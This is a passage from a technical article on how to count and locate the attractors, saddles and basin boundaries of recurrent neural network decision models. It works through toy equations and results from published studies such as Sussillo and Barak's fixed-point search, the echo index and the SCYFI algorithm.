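So far, each observer has given the same state the same coordinates at all times. If the coordinates can also change with time, the count can change too. In the system dx/dt = −x, every state decays to the sink at zero. With z = e^t x, the velocity becomes dz/dt = 0, so every state looks like a fixed point. With z = e^(2t) x, the velocity becomes dz/dt = z, so the sink appears to repel nearby states. Both are smooth recodings at each instant.

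A changing description can even create a two-way choice. Since x decays as e^(−t), the product a = e^t x recovers the starting value. Now let

z = a e^t / √(1 + a²(e^(2t) − 1))

The observer's report is the solution of dz/dt = z − z³ that starts from a, so the observer sees two sinks and a boundary between them. If x starts at 0.5 in one run and at −0.5 in another, both states are within 0.004 of zero after 5 units of time, but the observer reports 1.00 for the first and −1.00 for the second. The difference has almost vanished from the network, and the observer preserves it by magnifying it more and more.

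To rule this out, we can require the coordinates to stay fixed, or at least never to stretch or compress distances by more than a fixed factor. States that converge for one observer then converge for the other. Even so, a sink need not remain a fixed point. In steadily rotating coordinates, a sink away from the centre of rotation moves in a circle. The problem arises in practice because, as Chen and colleagues note, coordinate systems can vary between recording sessions and between subjects.

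### Do different networks have the same attractors?

The proof applies to one network described in several ways. To compare two networks, we ask whether any recoding turns the dynamics of one into those of the other. Researchers compared fixed points before anyone could search for such recodings directly.

The best-known comparison, *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, using four architectures, two activation functions and three sizes. In one task, the network had to remember the latest value, +1 or −1, on each of three input channels. A representative network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of values, and saddles between them with one, two or three unstable directions. The study moved the network's state slightly away from each fixed point 100 times,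 recorded where it went, and graphed the transitions.

The finding that fixed points varied less than geometry is based on these graphs. The researchers compared geometry using a standard measure based on the best linear alignment between two networks' activities. When the task was to add up a noisy signal, a trained and an untrained network could score as more alike on this measure than two trained networks with different activation functions.

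The study is good evidence that the task shapes the fixed points more than it shapes the geometry, but the agreement between the graphs is partly a product of the method. The researchers discarded the fewer than 10% of networks whose number of fixed points differed from the most common number. They also counted very slow points as fixed points, although a recoding can remove those. On the adding-up task, even the arrangement of fixed points varied with the activation function.

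*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* now cites the study as showing that networks trained on the same task converge to "dynamically equivalent solutions", which is more than the study established. Two networks can have matching graphs even if no recoding matches all their trajectories. A network of 64 units and one of 256 units cannot be recodings of each other, because a recoding preserves the number of dimensions. They could be equivalent only on some smaller surface within each state space.

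Later methods compare the dynamics more directly. Dynamical Similarity Analysis (2023) fits a matrix to each system that advances a set of measurements by one step, then looks for a rotation or reflection that aligns the two matrices. Godara and colleagues showed that this method can separate equivalent systems and match different ones. They compared a simple system, in which every state converges to one fixed point, with recoded copies of itself. The distance should have stayed at zero, but it rose to between 0.5 and 0.8. Their own method, which considers only alignments that come from a recoding of states, never gave more than about 0.08, though they had supplied it with a family of recodings that included the right one. They also described two systems that match perfectly under the infinite-dimensional counterpart of a rotation but can be distinguished by counting their fixed points, since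 one has four and the other six.

Moriel, Ricci and Nitzan (2023), in *Let's Do the Time-Warp-Attend*, used the invariance to train a classifier. They warped a simple oscillator in many ways and labelled each copy by whether it settled to a point or a cycle. The trained classifier also worked on quite different systems. A rival method that located fixed points directly was nearly perfect on clean data, but its accuracy on one test system fell to 56% with added noise.

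Chen and colleagues train a neural network to find the recoding. Their score is the average agreement between the two systems' directions of motion after recoding, where 1 is perfect agreement. For two versions of an oscillator whose cycles differ in shape, the best linear recoding scored 0.904 and a nonlinear one scored 0.971.

Two systems can have a high score of this kind but different numbers of attractors. For example, dx/dt = x² − 0.01 has a sink at x = −0.1, while dx/dt = x² + 0.01 has no fixed point. Over the range from −1 to 1, without any recoding, their average agreement is still 0.8, because they move in opposite directions only between −0.1 and 0.1, a tenth of the range. In Chen and colleagues' tests on 16-dimensional linear systems, equivalent pairs generally averaged only a little above 0.8.

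## How does the number of attractors depend on the input?

In the small example, dx/dt = x − x³ + u and dy/dt = −y, the input u is the evidence, and positive values favour right. At u = 0.2 the fixed points lie near x = −0.88, −0.21 and 1.09. The outer two are still sinks, but their eigenvalues in the x direction are −1.32 and −2.55, so the state recovers from a disturbance more slowly near the left sink than near the right one. The basin boundary has moved to x = −0.21, so a network that starts undecided at x = 0 goes right unless noise pushes it across the boundary.

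As u grows, the left-hand sink and the saddle approach each other. They meet at x = −1/√3 (about −0.58) when u reaches 2/(3√3) (about 0.385). For larger u, neither exists. At u = 0.5, the only attractor is a sink at x = 1.19. By symmetry, only a left-hand sink remains when u is below −0.385.

When the evidence is strong, the network still chooses correctly, but it has only one attractor. The count therefore has to be a function of the input u. It is two when |u| is below 0.385 and one when |u| is above it. Observers whose descriptions are related by a smooth recoding agree on this whole function, including the value of u at which the count drops.

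The lost sink leaves a slow point. At u = 0.4, a state that starts at x = −1 takes about 19 time units to reach x = 1, and x stays negative for the first 17. At u = 0.5, the state covers the same distance in about 6. A readout with a deadline of 10 units would therefore report "left" at u = 0.4, although the network no longer has a left-hand attractor.

The same thing happens in the decision model of Wong and Wang. When more than about 70% of the dots move together, the less favoured attractor meets the saddle and both disappear. At 51.2%, both choice attractors still exist, but the noise is too weak to carry the state to the wrong one. The model makes no errors in either case, so we can't infer the number of attractors from accuracy alone.

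### Waiting, choosing and remembering

A stimulus also changes the total input to the two groups, which u does not include. Roxin (2019), in *Drift–diffusion models for multiple-alternative forced-choice decision making*, splits the activity of two competing groups into half their difference and their average. In a linear circuit, the difference between the inputs drives the difference in activity, and the average input drives the average activity. In a nonlinear circuit, the average input can also determine whether the undecided state is stable.

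One equation is enough to show the effect. Let x again be the difference between the groups, with no evidence for either side, and let a coefficient a stand for the effect of the average input:

dx/dt = ax + x³ − x⁵

This is Roxin and Ledberg's positive-cubic case. For a = −0.1 there are five fixed points: sinks at 0 and ±0.94, and unstable points at ±0.34. For a = 0.1 there are three: sinks at ±1.04 and an unstable point at 0. (With a second variable that decays, as in the small example, the unstable points are saddles.)

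Suppose a is −0.1 before the stimulus and 0.1 during it. The network starts at 0. When the stimulus arrives, 0 becomes a saddle, and a small push sends the state towards one of the choice attractors. If x has passed 0.34 when the stimulus ends, the state moves to the sink at 0.94 and stays there, so the network retains the choice. If x is still 0.2, the state falls back to 0 and the choice is lost, as often happened in Wang's model after a brief stimulus.

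Roach, Churchland and Engel (2023), in *Choice selective inhibition drives stability and competition in decision circuits*, examined when a circuit has this full set of fixed points. They started from Wong and Wang's two-variable model, which already had the same arrangement, and required the circuit to stay at low, equal activity before the stimulus, raise one group at least 15 spikes per second above the other in response to it, and keep the difference afterwards. The circuit then needs eight fixed points in total, five without a stimulus and three with one. Without a stimulus, it has three attractors (a low state for waiting and two memory states) and two saddles, one between the low state and each memory state. With a stimulus, it has two choice attractors and one saddle between them.

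Researchers partly decide whether the network must remember its choice. Wong and Wang found that their circuit can also choose without memory attractors. The choice attractors then exist only while the stimulus lasts.

Roach and colleagues then varied the wiring. In most earlier models, inhibitory neurons suppress both choice groups equally. In this model, each inhibitory group could prefer one choice and mainly suppress either the excitatory group with the same preference ("ipsispecific" wiring) or the rival excitatory group ("contraspecific" wiring). Ipsispecific wiring stabilizes each excitatory group, while contraspecific wiring strengthens the competition between them.

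Without such a preference, the circuit had all eight fixed points only when the strength of excitation within each group was in a narrow range. When this excitation was weak, the choice attractors, the saddle between them and the memory attractors were missing. Contraspecific wiring restored them in that order. When the excitation was strong, the low state was missing instead, so the circuit had no stable state to stay in before a choice. Ipsispecific wiring restored the low state.

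Ipsispecific wiring also slowed decisions, because the circuit left the saddle more slowly. On difficult trials, these circuits were more accurate but more often failed to decide. As the wiring became stronger, the time constant for leaving the saddle grew without limit, until the saddle became an attractor in which both groups fire strongly. In the equation above, the saddle becomes an attractor when *a* is negative while the stimulus is on. The two choice attractors still existed, so the circuit now had three attractors. On neutral and difficult trials, it settled in the new one and made no choice. Easy stimuli could still push it to a choice attractor, because they make the two sides more unequal.

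With strong ipsispecific wiring, a circuit could reach a choice during the stimulus and lose it afterwards, because the memory attractors merged with the saddles of the unstimulated circuit and disappeared.

Roach and colleagues also trained 150 recurrent networks on the task. As the small model predicted, networks with stronger excitation within each group tended to have more ipsispecific inhibition (a correlation of 0.53). However, this correlation between connection strengths does not establish how many attractors each network has.

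### When both groups fire strongly

More input can create the both-high state without any change in wiring. Albantakis and Deco (2011), in *Changes of Mind in an Attractor Network of Decision-Making*, gave both groups of a decision network the same extra input and raised it from 0 to 200 spikes per second. They calculated the attractors with an approximation that replaces each population with its average.

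| Extra input to each group (spikes per second) | Attractors |
|---|---|
| 0 to about 20 | low state and two choice states |
| about 20 to 125 | two choice states |
| about 125 to 200 | two choice states and both-high state |

The network has exactly two attractors only in the middle range of inputs. Evidence for one side doesn't immediately remove the state in which both groups fire at high rates, but it makes the favoured group fire faster in that state and enlarges the basin of attraction of the favoured choice.

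Albantakis and Deco wanted to explain an experiment in which people moved a handle towards one of two targets and sometimes switched to the other on the way. Their network of 1,000 spiking neurons matched people's accuracy, reaction times and changes of mind with an input of 155 spikes per second. With an input of 95 spikes per second, the network changed its choice too rarely, even after they adjusted the decision threshold. With an input of 195, it changed its choice too often on difficult trials, and in most of those trials the two groups of neurons never separated.

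So the best-fitting network is close to the border between two attractors and three. This border is less sharp in the spiking network than in the approximation. At an input of 150 spikes per second, the both-high state lasted for more than three seconds in only 9 of 100 trials. Albantakis and Deco took this input as the one where the state first becomes stable, which is 25 spikes per second above the calculated value. Near the border, the network's activity stays between the two choices for longer, so new evidence has more time to reverse a decision.

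A third attractor may help with changes of mind in another way. *Quantifying the Landscape of Decision Making From Spiking Neural Networks* describes circuits that have two or three attractors when the evidence is balanced. When there are three, the third is the low state, and the network can switch from one choice to the other in two steps by passing through it.

### Input that keeps changing

All these counts hold the input constant, but real input rarely is. The dots flicker during a trial, and a moving robot's sensor readings change at every step. If u changes with time, the points where dx/dt = 0 move too, and the network may never settle at any of them. Holding the input constant is a good approximation only if the network settles much faster than the input changes.

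Otherwise the frozen counts can be too high or too low. Let u in the small example alternate between 0.5 and −0.5. Holding u at either value gives one sink. If each value lasts 10 time units, the state has time to cross over, and every run ends up following the input from side to side. If each lasts 0.1 units, the state responds almost only to the average input, which is zero. Runs that start near x = 1 or x = −1 then stay near where they started, so there are two stable responses.

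An input can shift the whole arrangement sideways, alternating between two frozen systems. The first has sinks at −1 and 1 and a saddle at 0, and the second has sinks at 0.5 and 2.5 and a saddle at 1.5. Each has two sinks, but if each input lasts long enough, every run eventually alternates between 1 and 0.5, so there is only one response.

When the input changes, one therefore counts the network's stable responses to a whole input sequence. The best-known special case is the echo state property. Under Tan and colleagues' definition, two copies of a network that have always received the same input must be in the same state, whatever states they started from, so the state depends only on the input.

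Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues (2020), in *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks*, point out a weakness in the formal definition of the echo state property, which requires exactly one sequence of states to fit the input for all past and future time. In their example, the input to a one-unit network makes the zero state attracting before time 0 and repelling afterwards. Only the sequence that stays at zero can be extended back indefinitely, so the network has the property. Yet if the network starts in any other state at time 0, it goes to one of two values. A decision circuit behaves in a similar way when a stimulus makes its waiting state unstable.

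Their echo index avoids this problem because it requires attraction at all times. A stable response is a sequence of states x[k], defined for every past and future step k, that obeys the network's rule under the given input. At every step it must have a neighbourhood of states that converge to it, and the speed of convergence must have a guaranteed minimum that does not depend on the starting time. The echo index is n if

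- n such responses together attract all starting states except a set of arbitrarily small volume, and
- the responses always stay at least some fixed distance apart.

The excluded set covers the neighbourhood of the basin boundaries. If no finite set of responses meets these conditions, the index is indefinite.

Under constant input, a network has echo index n if its only attractors are n sinks whose basins fill the state space except for the basin boundaries. If an attractor is a cycle, the echo index can differ from the number of attractors. The rule x[k+1] = −tanh(2x[k]) has one attractor, a cycle between about 0.96 and −0.96, but its echo index is 2 because two runs can stay out of step forever. Both responses switch sign at every step, so an echo index of 2 does not guarantee a lasting choice.

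The small example with changing evidence has exactly two stable responses, neither of them a fixed point, if |u| always stays below some limit smaller than 0.385. The velocity at x = 0.58 is then always positive, so states to the right of that point cannot cross back, and any two of them converge. Likewise, states to the left of −0.58 stay there and converge. Between −0.58 and 0.58 states move apart, so only one path can stay in the middle forever.

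Ceni and colleagues also trained a 500-unit network on a task that needs two responses. The network received two changing signals and had to copy the first in an "on" context and the second in an "off" context. Brief pulses on two further inputs, about one per 100 steps on each, set the context, which the network had to hold until a pulse changed it. After training, the researchers switched off the pulses and ran the network with the same signals from 100 random starting states. Every run converged to one of two responses, one for each context.

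This is good evidence for an echo index of 2 under that input, but 100 runs can miss a small basin. The next section covers the search for further attractors. The index also depends on leaving out the pulses. If each pulse sets the context regardless of the previous context, runs from all starting states should converge once the pulses return, and the index should be 1.

### Weak and strong forcing

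Ceni and colleagues proved that if a network has n suitably stable fixed points under a constant input, it still has at least n stable responses when the input varies by a small enough amount around that constant value. Each of these fixed points becomes a response that moves around near the original point.

Strong external input, by contrast, leaves the network with only one response if it dominates the total input to every unit. A tanh unit responds almost identically to all large totals of the same sign, so differences between network states nearly vanish in a single step. The proof requires the external input to reach every unit and excludes input directions in which its effects on some unit nearly cancel.

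Their one-unit example, x[k+1] = tanh(1.01x[k] + wu[k+1]), shows what happens between these extremes. Without input it has sinks near 0.17 and −0.17. With u random between −1 and 1, input too weak to remove either sink (w below about 0.0007) leaves two responses. At w = 0.01 there is one response, which switches between the neighbourhoods of the two former sinks. Copies of the unit that start in different neighbourhoods eventually switch together, because the input determines when they switch. A plot of this activity could still show two clusters, which an analyst could mistake for two attractors.

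Ashwin and Ceni (2023), in *Transitions in echo index and dependence on input repetitions*, studied inputs that jump between a few fixed values. They found that the echo index equals the number of attractors without input when forcing is weak, and falls to one when forcing is strong and lasts long enough. At intermediate strengths, the index also depends on how long each value lasts. In a two-unit network, one input value gave two sinks and the other gave one. About 30 consecutive steps of the second value were enough to make all runs converge. Convergence took this long partly because a sink that has only just disappeared leaves a slow point, like the one at u = 0.4 above. With shorter stretches of the second value, two responses could survive if the first value lasted long enough in between.

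Ashwin and Ceni also describe two rules that each have one attracting fixed point but produce infinitely many stable responses when they alternate at every step. Their simulations suggest that repeating each rule at least twice leaves only one stable response.

The echo index describes a network's long-run behavior, which limits its use for studying decisions. When Ashwin and Ceni estimated it from 50 starting states, runs of 100 steps were too short for all the states to come together, and the boundary between one response and two became clear only at about 2,000 steps. The index also depends on input outside the trial. Ceni and colleagues proved that we can usually reduce the index to one by changing only the input's very distant past and future. To find out whether a network can hold a choice during a delay, we should therefore calculate the index as if the delay's input continued indefinitely.

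### A choice that is only a trace of the input

If a network's echo index is one for the input it is receiving, two copies of the network that get this input for long enough end up in nearly the same state. If a decoder can still distinguish left trials from right trials, "left" and "right" must be traces of the input the network received earlier. The maze network may be an example.

If the network has the echo state property for every input sequence in some bounded range, the trace must also fade. Singh, Sankaranarayanan and Raman (2025), in *Contraction, Criticality, and Capacity*, prove this for networks whose rule never stretches differences by more than a fixed factor. The influence of an old input then shrinks geometrically over time. *State-space fading memory* (2026) gives a related definition in which a "memory kernel" limits how much an old difference in input can affect the output.

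Differences between states can fade slowly, however. Ceni and colleagues show that a tanh network without output feedback has an echo index of one under every input if the largest factor by which its recurrent weight matrix stretches any vector is below 1. If that factor is 0.9 and the leak rate is 0.0181, as in the maze network, this guarantees only that a difference halves in about 380 steps. That is longer than one loop of the maze, so a decoder could work perfectly throughout a lap without a second attractor.

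An index of one for a single long sequence is weaker evidence, because the context network should have an index of one when pulses keep arriving, yet between pulses it holds either context with no built-in time limit. *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory* (Vecoven, Ernst and Drion, 2020) describes units designed for such memory. Each can settle into different stable states depending on its past and its inputs, so it keeps information that would fade in a network with only one response. Random noise can also reduce the index to one, as the random input did at w = 0.01, if we treat it as part of the input and it is strong enough to flip the choice now and then.

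The frozen-sensor test for the maze network also works with changing input, as long as both copies receive the same sequence. To pass, the two copies must stay apart indefinitely, and each must stay on the side where it started.

### One recoding for all inputs

A decision often has to outlast its stimulus, so an observer must be able to follow the same choice from one input to the next. Choosing a valid smooth recoding for each input separately does not guarantee this. Suppose an observer of the small example records x while u = 0.2 and −x after u returns to zero. Both recodings are smooth, and the observer correctly counts two sinks in each period. But a network that settles at 1.09 during the stimulus and moves to 1 afterwards appears to jump from 1.09 to about −1, as if its choice had reversed. An analyst can make this mistake by running separate principal component analyses on the stimulus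 and the delay, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary.

The solution is to use one recoding h for every input. If the network's rule is x[k+1] = f(x[k], u[k]), the second observer's rule is

z[k+1] = h(f(h⁻¹(z[k]), u[k]))

*A Data-Driven Koopman-Behavioral Distance for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses this form for systems with an outside input. The observer may measure u in different units, but h must not depend on u.

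A shared recoding preserves the attractors at each input and the connections between attractors at different inputs. Ashwin and Ceni define these connections by which basin each attractor under one input lies in under the next. In the small example, when the input switches from u = 0.2 to u = 0, a state at the sink at −0.88 moves to the sink at −1, and a state at the sink at 1.09 moves to the sink at 1. When the input switches from u = 0 to u = 0.5, states at both sinks move to the sink at 1.19, which erases a remembered "left".

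Two networks can have the same number of attractors at every constant input but differ in which attractor they move to when the input changes, so one can keep a choice when the stimulus ends while the other reverses it. In the circuits of Roach and colleagues that have lost their memory attractors, both choices lead back to the low state. Once the circuit has settled there, no recoding can recover which choice it made.

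## How can every attractor of a trained network be found?

If we know all the weights of a trained network and hold its input constant, we can start it in any state and run it for as long as we like. Every run that settles gives us an attractor. It is therefore easy to find some attractors, but much harder to show that there are no others, because a state space with hundreds of dimensions can contain many attractors that no run has reached.

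### Searching for states where the network stops

Running a network forwards almost never leads to a saddle, since nearly every state close to a saddle eventually moves away from it. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, got round this by turning the search into a minimisation problem. For a network with the rule dx/dt = F(x), they defined

q(x) = ½ |F(x)|²

The quantity q is zero at every fixed point and positive everywhere else, so minimising it can lead to saddles as well as sinks. But q can have many separate minima, and each run of the optimiser finds only one. Sussillo and Barak therefore repeated the search from many states that the network had visited during its task.

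In their main example, a network of 1,000 units had to remember three bits, which brief input pulses could change. From 600 starting states, they found 26 fixed points. Eight were sinks, one for each combination of bits. Two had four unstable directions each, and the other 16 were saddles with one unstable direction. To test whether a saddle mattered for the task, they gradually increased the size of the pulse that flips one bit. The state passed closer to the saddle each time until, with a large enough pulse, it crossed to the new sink.

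Researchers still use this method, and its results depend on where each search starts. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) starts six searches for each of a network's two rhythms, one from the average activity during that rhythm and five from slightly perturbed copies of that average. These searches are a sensible way to find a fixed point near the rhythm, but they provide hardly any evidence about the rest of the state space.

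### Real attractors with no role, and errors of analysis

A spurious attractor may really exist in the network but have no part in the choice. The classic examples are the mixture states of Hopfield networks, which store patterns of +1s and −1s. The weight between two units is proportional to the product of their values, summed over all stored patterns. Each unit repeatedly takes the sign of its total input.

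Suppose a large network of this kind stores three random patterns, for "left", "right" and "wait", and each unit is set to the value it has in at least two of them. This mixture agrees with each pattern in about three-quarters of the units, so all three patterns contribute equally to the inputs. Each unit's input then has the sign of the majority, so the unit keeps its value. Flipping a few units doesn't change these signs, so the mixture is a sink, although nobody stored it. The same calculation works if we first reverse all the signs in one or more patterns, which gives eight mixtures in total. With the three patterns and their three reversed copies, a network that was meant to have three sinks has at least 14.

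Trained networks may have such attractors too. *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020) let a navigation network relax and tested how well a decoder could recover the agent's position from its state. Accuracy began to fall after about 25 extra steps, which the study attributes to convergence to "irrelevant fixed points". Any stable ones would still count as attractors, even if they are irrelevant to navigation. If a decision network had an extra attractor of this kind, the claim that it has exactly two would be false, even if the network never reached the extra one during a trial.

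Other spurious attractors exist only in the analysis, and most of these are slow points mistaken for fixed points. The small example, dx/dt = x − x³ + u, loses its left-hand sink at u = 0.38490. At u = 0.38500 the state still slows to a speed of about 0.0001 near x = −0.58, where q is about 5 × 10⁻⁹. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024) counts points with q below 10⁻⁸ as fixed points. By that standard, the small example would still have a fixed point on the left, even though every state leaves the area within about 240 time units and goes right.

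Some slow points are particularly easy to mistake for sinks. *A ghost mechanism* (2025) calls a slow point a "ghost" if it attracts along every direction except the one in which the state is moving. Nearby states converge on a narrow channel and then move slowly along it, so in a short simulation they appear to converge to a sink.

The choice of threshold can change the description of a network. Marraffa and colleagues object that analysts choose it subjectively. In their context-dependent decision network with the sensory input off, earlier researchers had described a row of slow points as a line attractor, but Marraffa and colleagues found a single sink with a slow one-dimensional path leading to it.

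To check a candidate, Sussillo and Barak let the optimiser run to its numerical limit and accepted a fixed point only if q had fallen to about the optimiser's tolerance, which they set to 10⁻³⁰ for the three-bit network. The Jacobian matrix J provides another check. The gradient of q is JᵀF, so if q has a minimum where F is not zero, J must have an eigenvalue of zero. A sink with no eigenvalue close to zero is therefore easy to tell from a ghost.

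A third check is to run the network from the candidate for much longer than a trial. Sussillo and Barak did this with a 100-unit network that averages the last two pulses it received. It had a sheet of slow points but only two true fixed points. A trial lasted about 30 seconds, and they used runs of 1,000 seconds to see how the states drifted across the sheet.

### Why there must be a boundary

If a network has two attractors, some states must belong to neither basin. A state in a basin gets close to its attractor in a finite time, and any state that starts near enough to the first state will follow it there. So every state in a basin is surrounded by states in the same basin.

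Any continuous path from the left sink to the right one has a point where it first leaves the left basin. This point is not in the left basin, because then the path would stay in that basin a little longer. It is not in any other basin either, because then the states just before it would be in that basin too. It must therefore be a boundary state.

We can find such a point by bisection. We start the network halfway along a path between the sinks, see where it goes, and keep halving the part of the path whose ends lead to different sinks. Dabholkar and Barak (2025), in *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, did this with a 64-unit network that stores one bit. If a midpoint leads to neither sink, the search may have found a third attractor.

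A boundary state stays on the boundary as it moves. If its path remains in a bounded region, it must approach something that lies in the boundary, and in the simplest case this is a saddle. But a network can have two sinks and one saddle without the saddle being on the boundary between them. Let r be the distance from the centre of a plane and φ the angle, with

dr/dt = −r(1 − r²)(4 − r²)
dφ/dt = 4 − r² + r sin φ

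This system has exactly three fixed points: a sink at the centre, another sink at r = 2 and φ = 180°, and a saddle at r = 2 and φ = 0. Every state with r below 1 goes to the centre, and every state with r above 1 goes to the other sink, except for those that flow into the saddle. The boundary of the central basin is the circle r = 1, an unstable cycle. A list of the fixed points leaves out this cycle and looks like the standard picture of a binary choice.

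If we start two runs slightly off the saddle, on opposite sides along its unstable direction, both end at the same sink. If the saddle separated left from right, they would end at different sinks.

Dabholkar and Barak give an example with no fixed points. The state circles a centre at a constant speed while its distance from the centre, r, changes at the rate (r − 2) − (r − 2)³. The cycles at r = 1 and r = 3 are stable, and the unstable cycle at r = 2 is the boundary between their basins. The centre itself is excluded because the rule isn't continuous there. Minimising q would find neither the attractors nor the boundary.

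Eisenmann and colleagues show two-variable, discrete-time systems where a sink's basin ends at the stable manifold of a saddle cycle with three or four states. A basin boundary may also contain a chaotic set, in which case it can be fractal.

### Counting sinks against saddles

We can sometimes check a list of fixed points by addition. Suppose the motion points inwards everywhere on the surface of a ball, and no fixed point inside has an eigenvalue with zero real part. We give each fixed point inside the ball the value +1 if it has an even number of unstable directions and −1 if it has an odd number. By the Poincaré–Hopf theorem, these values must add up to 1. If every fixed point is either a sink or a saddle with one unstable direction, sinks therefore outnumber saddles by one.

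The rule is easiest to see with one variable. The velocity is positive at the left end of the interval and negative at the right end. Its graph crosses zero downwards at a sink and upwards at an unstable point, so sinks must outnumber unstable points by one.

With more variables, we can gradually change the network's rule F(x) into −x by raising s from 0 to 1 in the mixture (1 − s)F(x) − sx. The motion on the ball's surface points inwards for every value of s, so no fixed point can enter or leave the ball. Inside it, fixed points can appear or disappear only in groups whose values cancel, as the left-hand sink and the saddle did in the small example. The only fixed point of dx/dt = −x is a sink, with a value of 1, so the original total is also 1.

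Networks with tanh units meet the condition about the surface. In a rule such as τ dh/dt = −h + tanh(…), the vector of tanh terms has length at most √N, so −h dominates outside that radius. ReLU units, which output zero for negative totals and the total itself otherwise, have no upper limit, so we have to check the condition separately for them.

The table shows how many fixed points of each type several systems have. The third system is three independent copies of dx/dt = x − x³, an idealised three-bit memory. Its fixed points lie at the corners, edge midpoints, face centres and centre of a cube.

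| System | Sinks | 1 unstable direction | 2 | 3 | 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small example, u = 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Decision circuit with a waiting state and two memory states | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Three independent bits | 8 | 12 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fixed points found in the trained three-bit network | 8 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −6 |

The last row does not add up to 1, so Sussillo and Barak's list must be missing at least seven fixed points with a value of +1, provided that none of the fixed points is degenerate. A simpler reason to doubt the list is that it has 26 fixed points, when the total should be odd. Without input, their equations have no constant term, so the state with every unit at zero is a fixed point, and all the others come in mirror-image pairs.

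Sussillo and Barak looked for fixed points near the states the network uses and did not try to find them all. The missing ones may all be unstable, but we cannot tell from the sum, because a sink and a point with two unstable directions add the same value to it.

A sum of 1 does not show that a list is complete either. Missing one sink and one saddle leaves the total unchanged, as the first two rows show. Cycles do not affect the sum. If we keep the equation for dr/dt from the last section's circle example but set dφ/dt = 1, the only fixed point is the sink at the centre, so the sum is 1, but there is a second attractor, a cycle at r = 2. For most inputs to their sine-wave network, Sussillo and Barak found one fixed point, with two unstable directions, so the sum is 1 although the list contains no attractor.

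For networks that move in steps, a fixed point's value is −1 if an odd number of its eigenvalues are real and greater than 1, and +1 otherwise. The network's rule must also map the ball into itself. The rule x[k+1] = −tanh(2x[k]) has a single fixed point, with an eigenvalue of −2, and its only attractor is a two-step cycle. The fixed point's value is +1, so the sum is correct even though the point is unstable.

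### Solving a ReLU network region by region

ReLU networks allow a more exact search. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, and as long as this pattern of ons and offs stays the same, the whole network is linear. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, used this in an algorithm called SCYFI, short for Searcher for Cycles and Fixed points. Their networks follow the rule

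z[k+1] = A z[k] + W max(0, z[k]) + h

where A and W are matrices of weights and h is a constant. For a given pattern, let D be a diagonal matrix with 1 for each unit that is on and 0 for each that is off. The only possible fixed point is then

z* = (I − A − WD)⁻¹ h

as long as the inverse exists. If the signs of z* match the pattern we assumed, z* is a real fixed point. If they don't, it is "virtual" and we discard it.

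A single unit can show both outcomes. Let z[k+1] = 0.5z[k] + max(0, z[k]) − 1. Assuming the unit is off gives z = −2, which is negative and therefore real. Assuming it is on gives z = 2, which is positive and therefore also real. The first is a sink and the second is unstable. With +1 in place of −1, the "off" solution is 2 and the "on" solution is −2. Both are virtual, so the unit has no fixed point.

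With M ReLU units there are 2^M patterns, and a cycle of k steps has about 2^(Mk) combinations of them. To avoid trying them all, SCYFI starts with a random pattern, and if the solution is virtual, it uses the signs of that solution as the next pattern. If the search starts repeating patterns, as it would for the unit with +1, the algorithm restarts from a new random pattern.

In tests on two-unit networks, the number of patterns that SCYFI tried before it found a cycle grew only about linearly with the cycle's length. The solutions are exact apart from rounding, but the search is a heuristic. The 2023 paper proves fast convergence only under special conditions on the weights, and describes strict guarantees as hard to derive. The analyst also has to choose a maximum cycle length. In a network trained on recordings of a neuron, a limit below 39 steps would have missed the attractor that corresponds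 to spiking.

The paper also calculates how many random starts are needed to visit all R possible starting patterns. Its formula is ln ε / ln(1 − 1/R), where ε is the accepted chance of failure, which gives 191 starts for 64 patterns and ε = 0.05. However, the derivation uses the chance of missing one particular pattern. About 455 starts would be enough to visit all 64 with the same accepted chance of failure. For a network this small, we could instead start from each of the 64 patterns in turn.

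### Tracing the boundary in a two-choice network

A list of fixed points does not show which of them separates the basins, so the next step is to find the boundary. The 2025 algorithm of Eisenmann and colleagues starts from a saddle that SCYFI found. Within the saddle's linear region, the stable manifold is flat, and the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues have magnitudes below 1 span it. The algorithm picks random points on this flat piece and runs the network's rule backwards until they enter neighbouring regions. There it fits a new flat or curved piece through the points, and it repeats these steps until it has covered the regions it can reach.

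A network can be run backwards only if each state has exactly one predecessor, which may not be true of a trained ReLU network. Eisenmann and colleagues therefore added a penalty during training that discourages regions from folding over one another. In one set of tests, applying the penalty to only 1% of the regions made the rule almost fully invertible.

Their two-choice network has 15 units, six ReLUs and nine linear, so it has 2⁶ = 64 linear regions. They trained it on a decision model with two excitatory groups, one inhibitory group and equal input to both sides. SCYFI found the two sinks and the saddle between them. The boundary the algorithm traced from the saddle is a 14-dimensional surface.

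To measure how well they had traced the boundary, they started the network at many states and divided each path's smallest squared distance to the saddle by its squared distance at the start. A state exactly on the boundary should give zero. The median ratio was 0.00011 for states on the traced surface and 0.36 for random states in the surrounding area. The score is the share of random states with a higher ratio than every state on the surface, minus the median ratio on the surface. It was about 0.95, where 1 is perfect. For a 25-unit network trained on a neuron's voltage, it was 0.76.

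The score is good evidence that most of the traced surface leads to this saddle, but it doesn't show whether the network has other boundaries. Eisenmann and colleagues point out that their method depends on finding all the relevant saddles first.

They concluded that the two choices have about equal weight because the two sinks are almost equally far from the boundary (0.34 and 0.32). But these distances depend on the coordinates. Even in fixed coordinates, the shortest distance does not determine how often each choice wins, which also depends on where trials start and on the noise. The symmetry of the original model is a better argument for equal weight, because swapping its two excitatory groups leaves the equations unchanged. However, the trained network may have learned this symmetry only approximately.

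For networks without ReLUs, Dabholkar and Barak look for a function ψ that grows at a constant rate along every path, so that ψ(x(t)) = ψ(x(0))e^(λt) with λ above zero. On the boundary, ψ should be zero. For dx/dt = x − x³ and λ = 1, one solution is

ψ(x) = x / √|1 − x²|

which is zero at the unstable point and infinite at both sinks. In larger systems they train a separate neural network to approximate ψ. They checked it on their 64-unit memory network by drawing curved paths between the two sinks and simulating 100 points along each. The function located the crossings accurately, and it also worked for the boundary at r = 2 that contains no fixed points.

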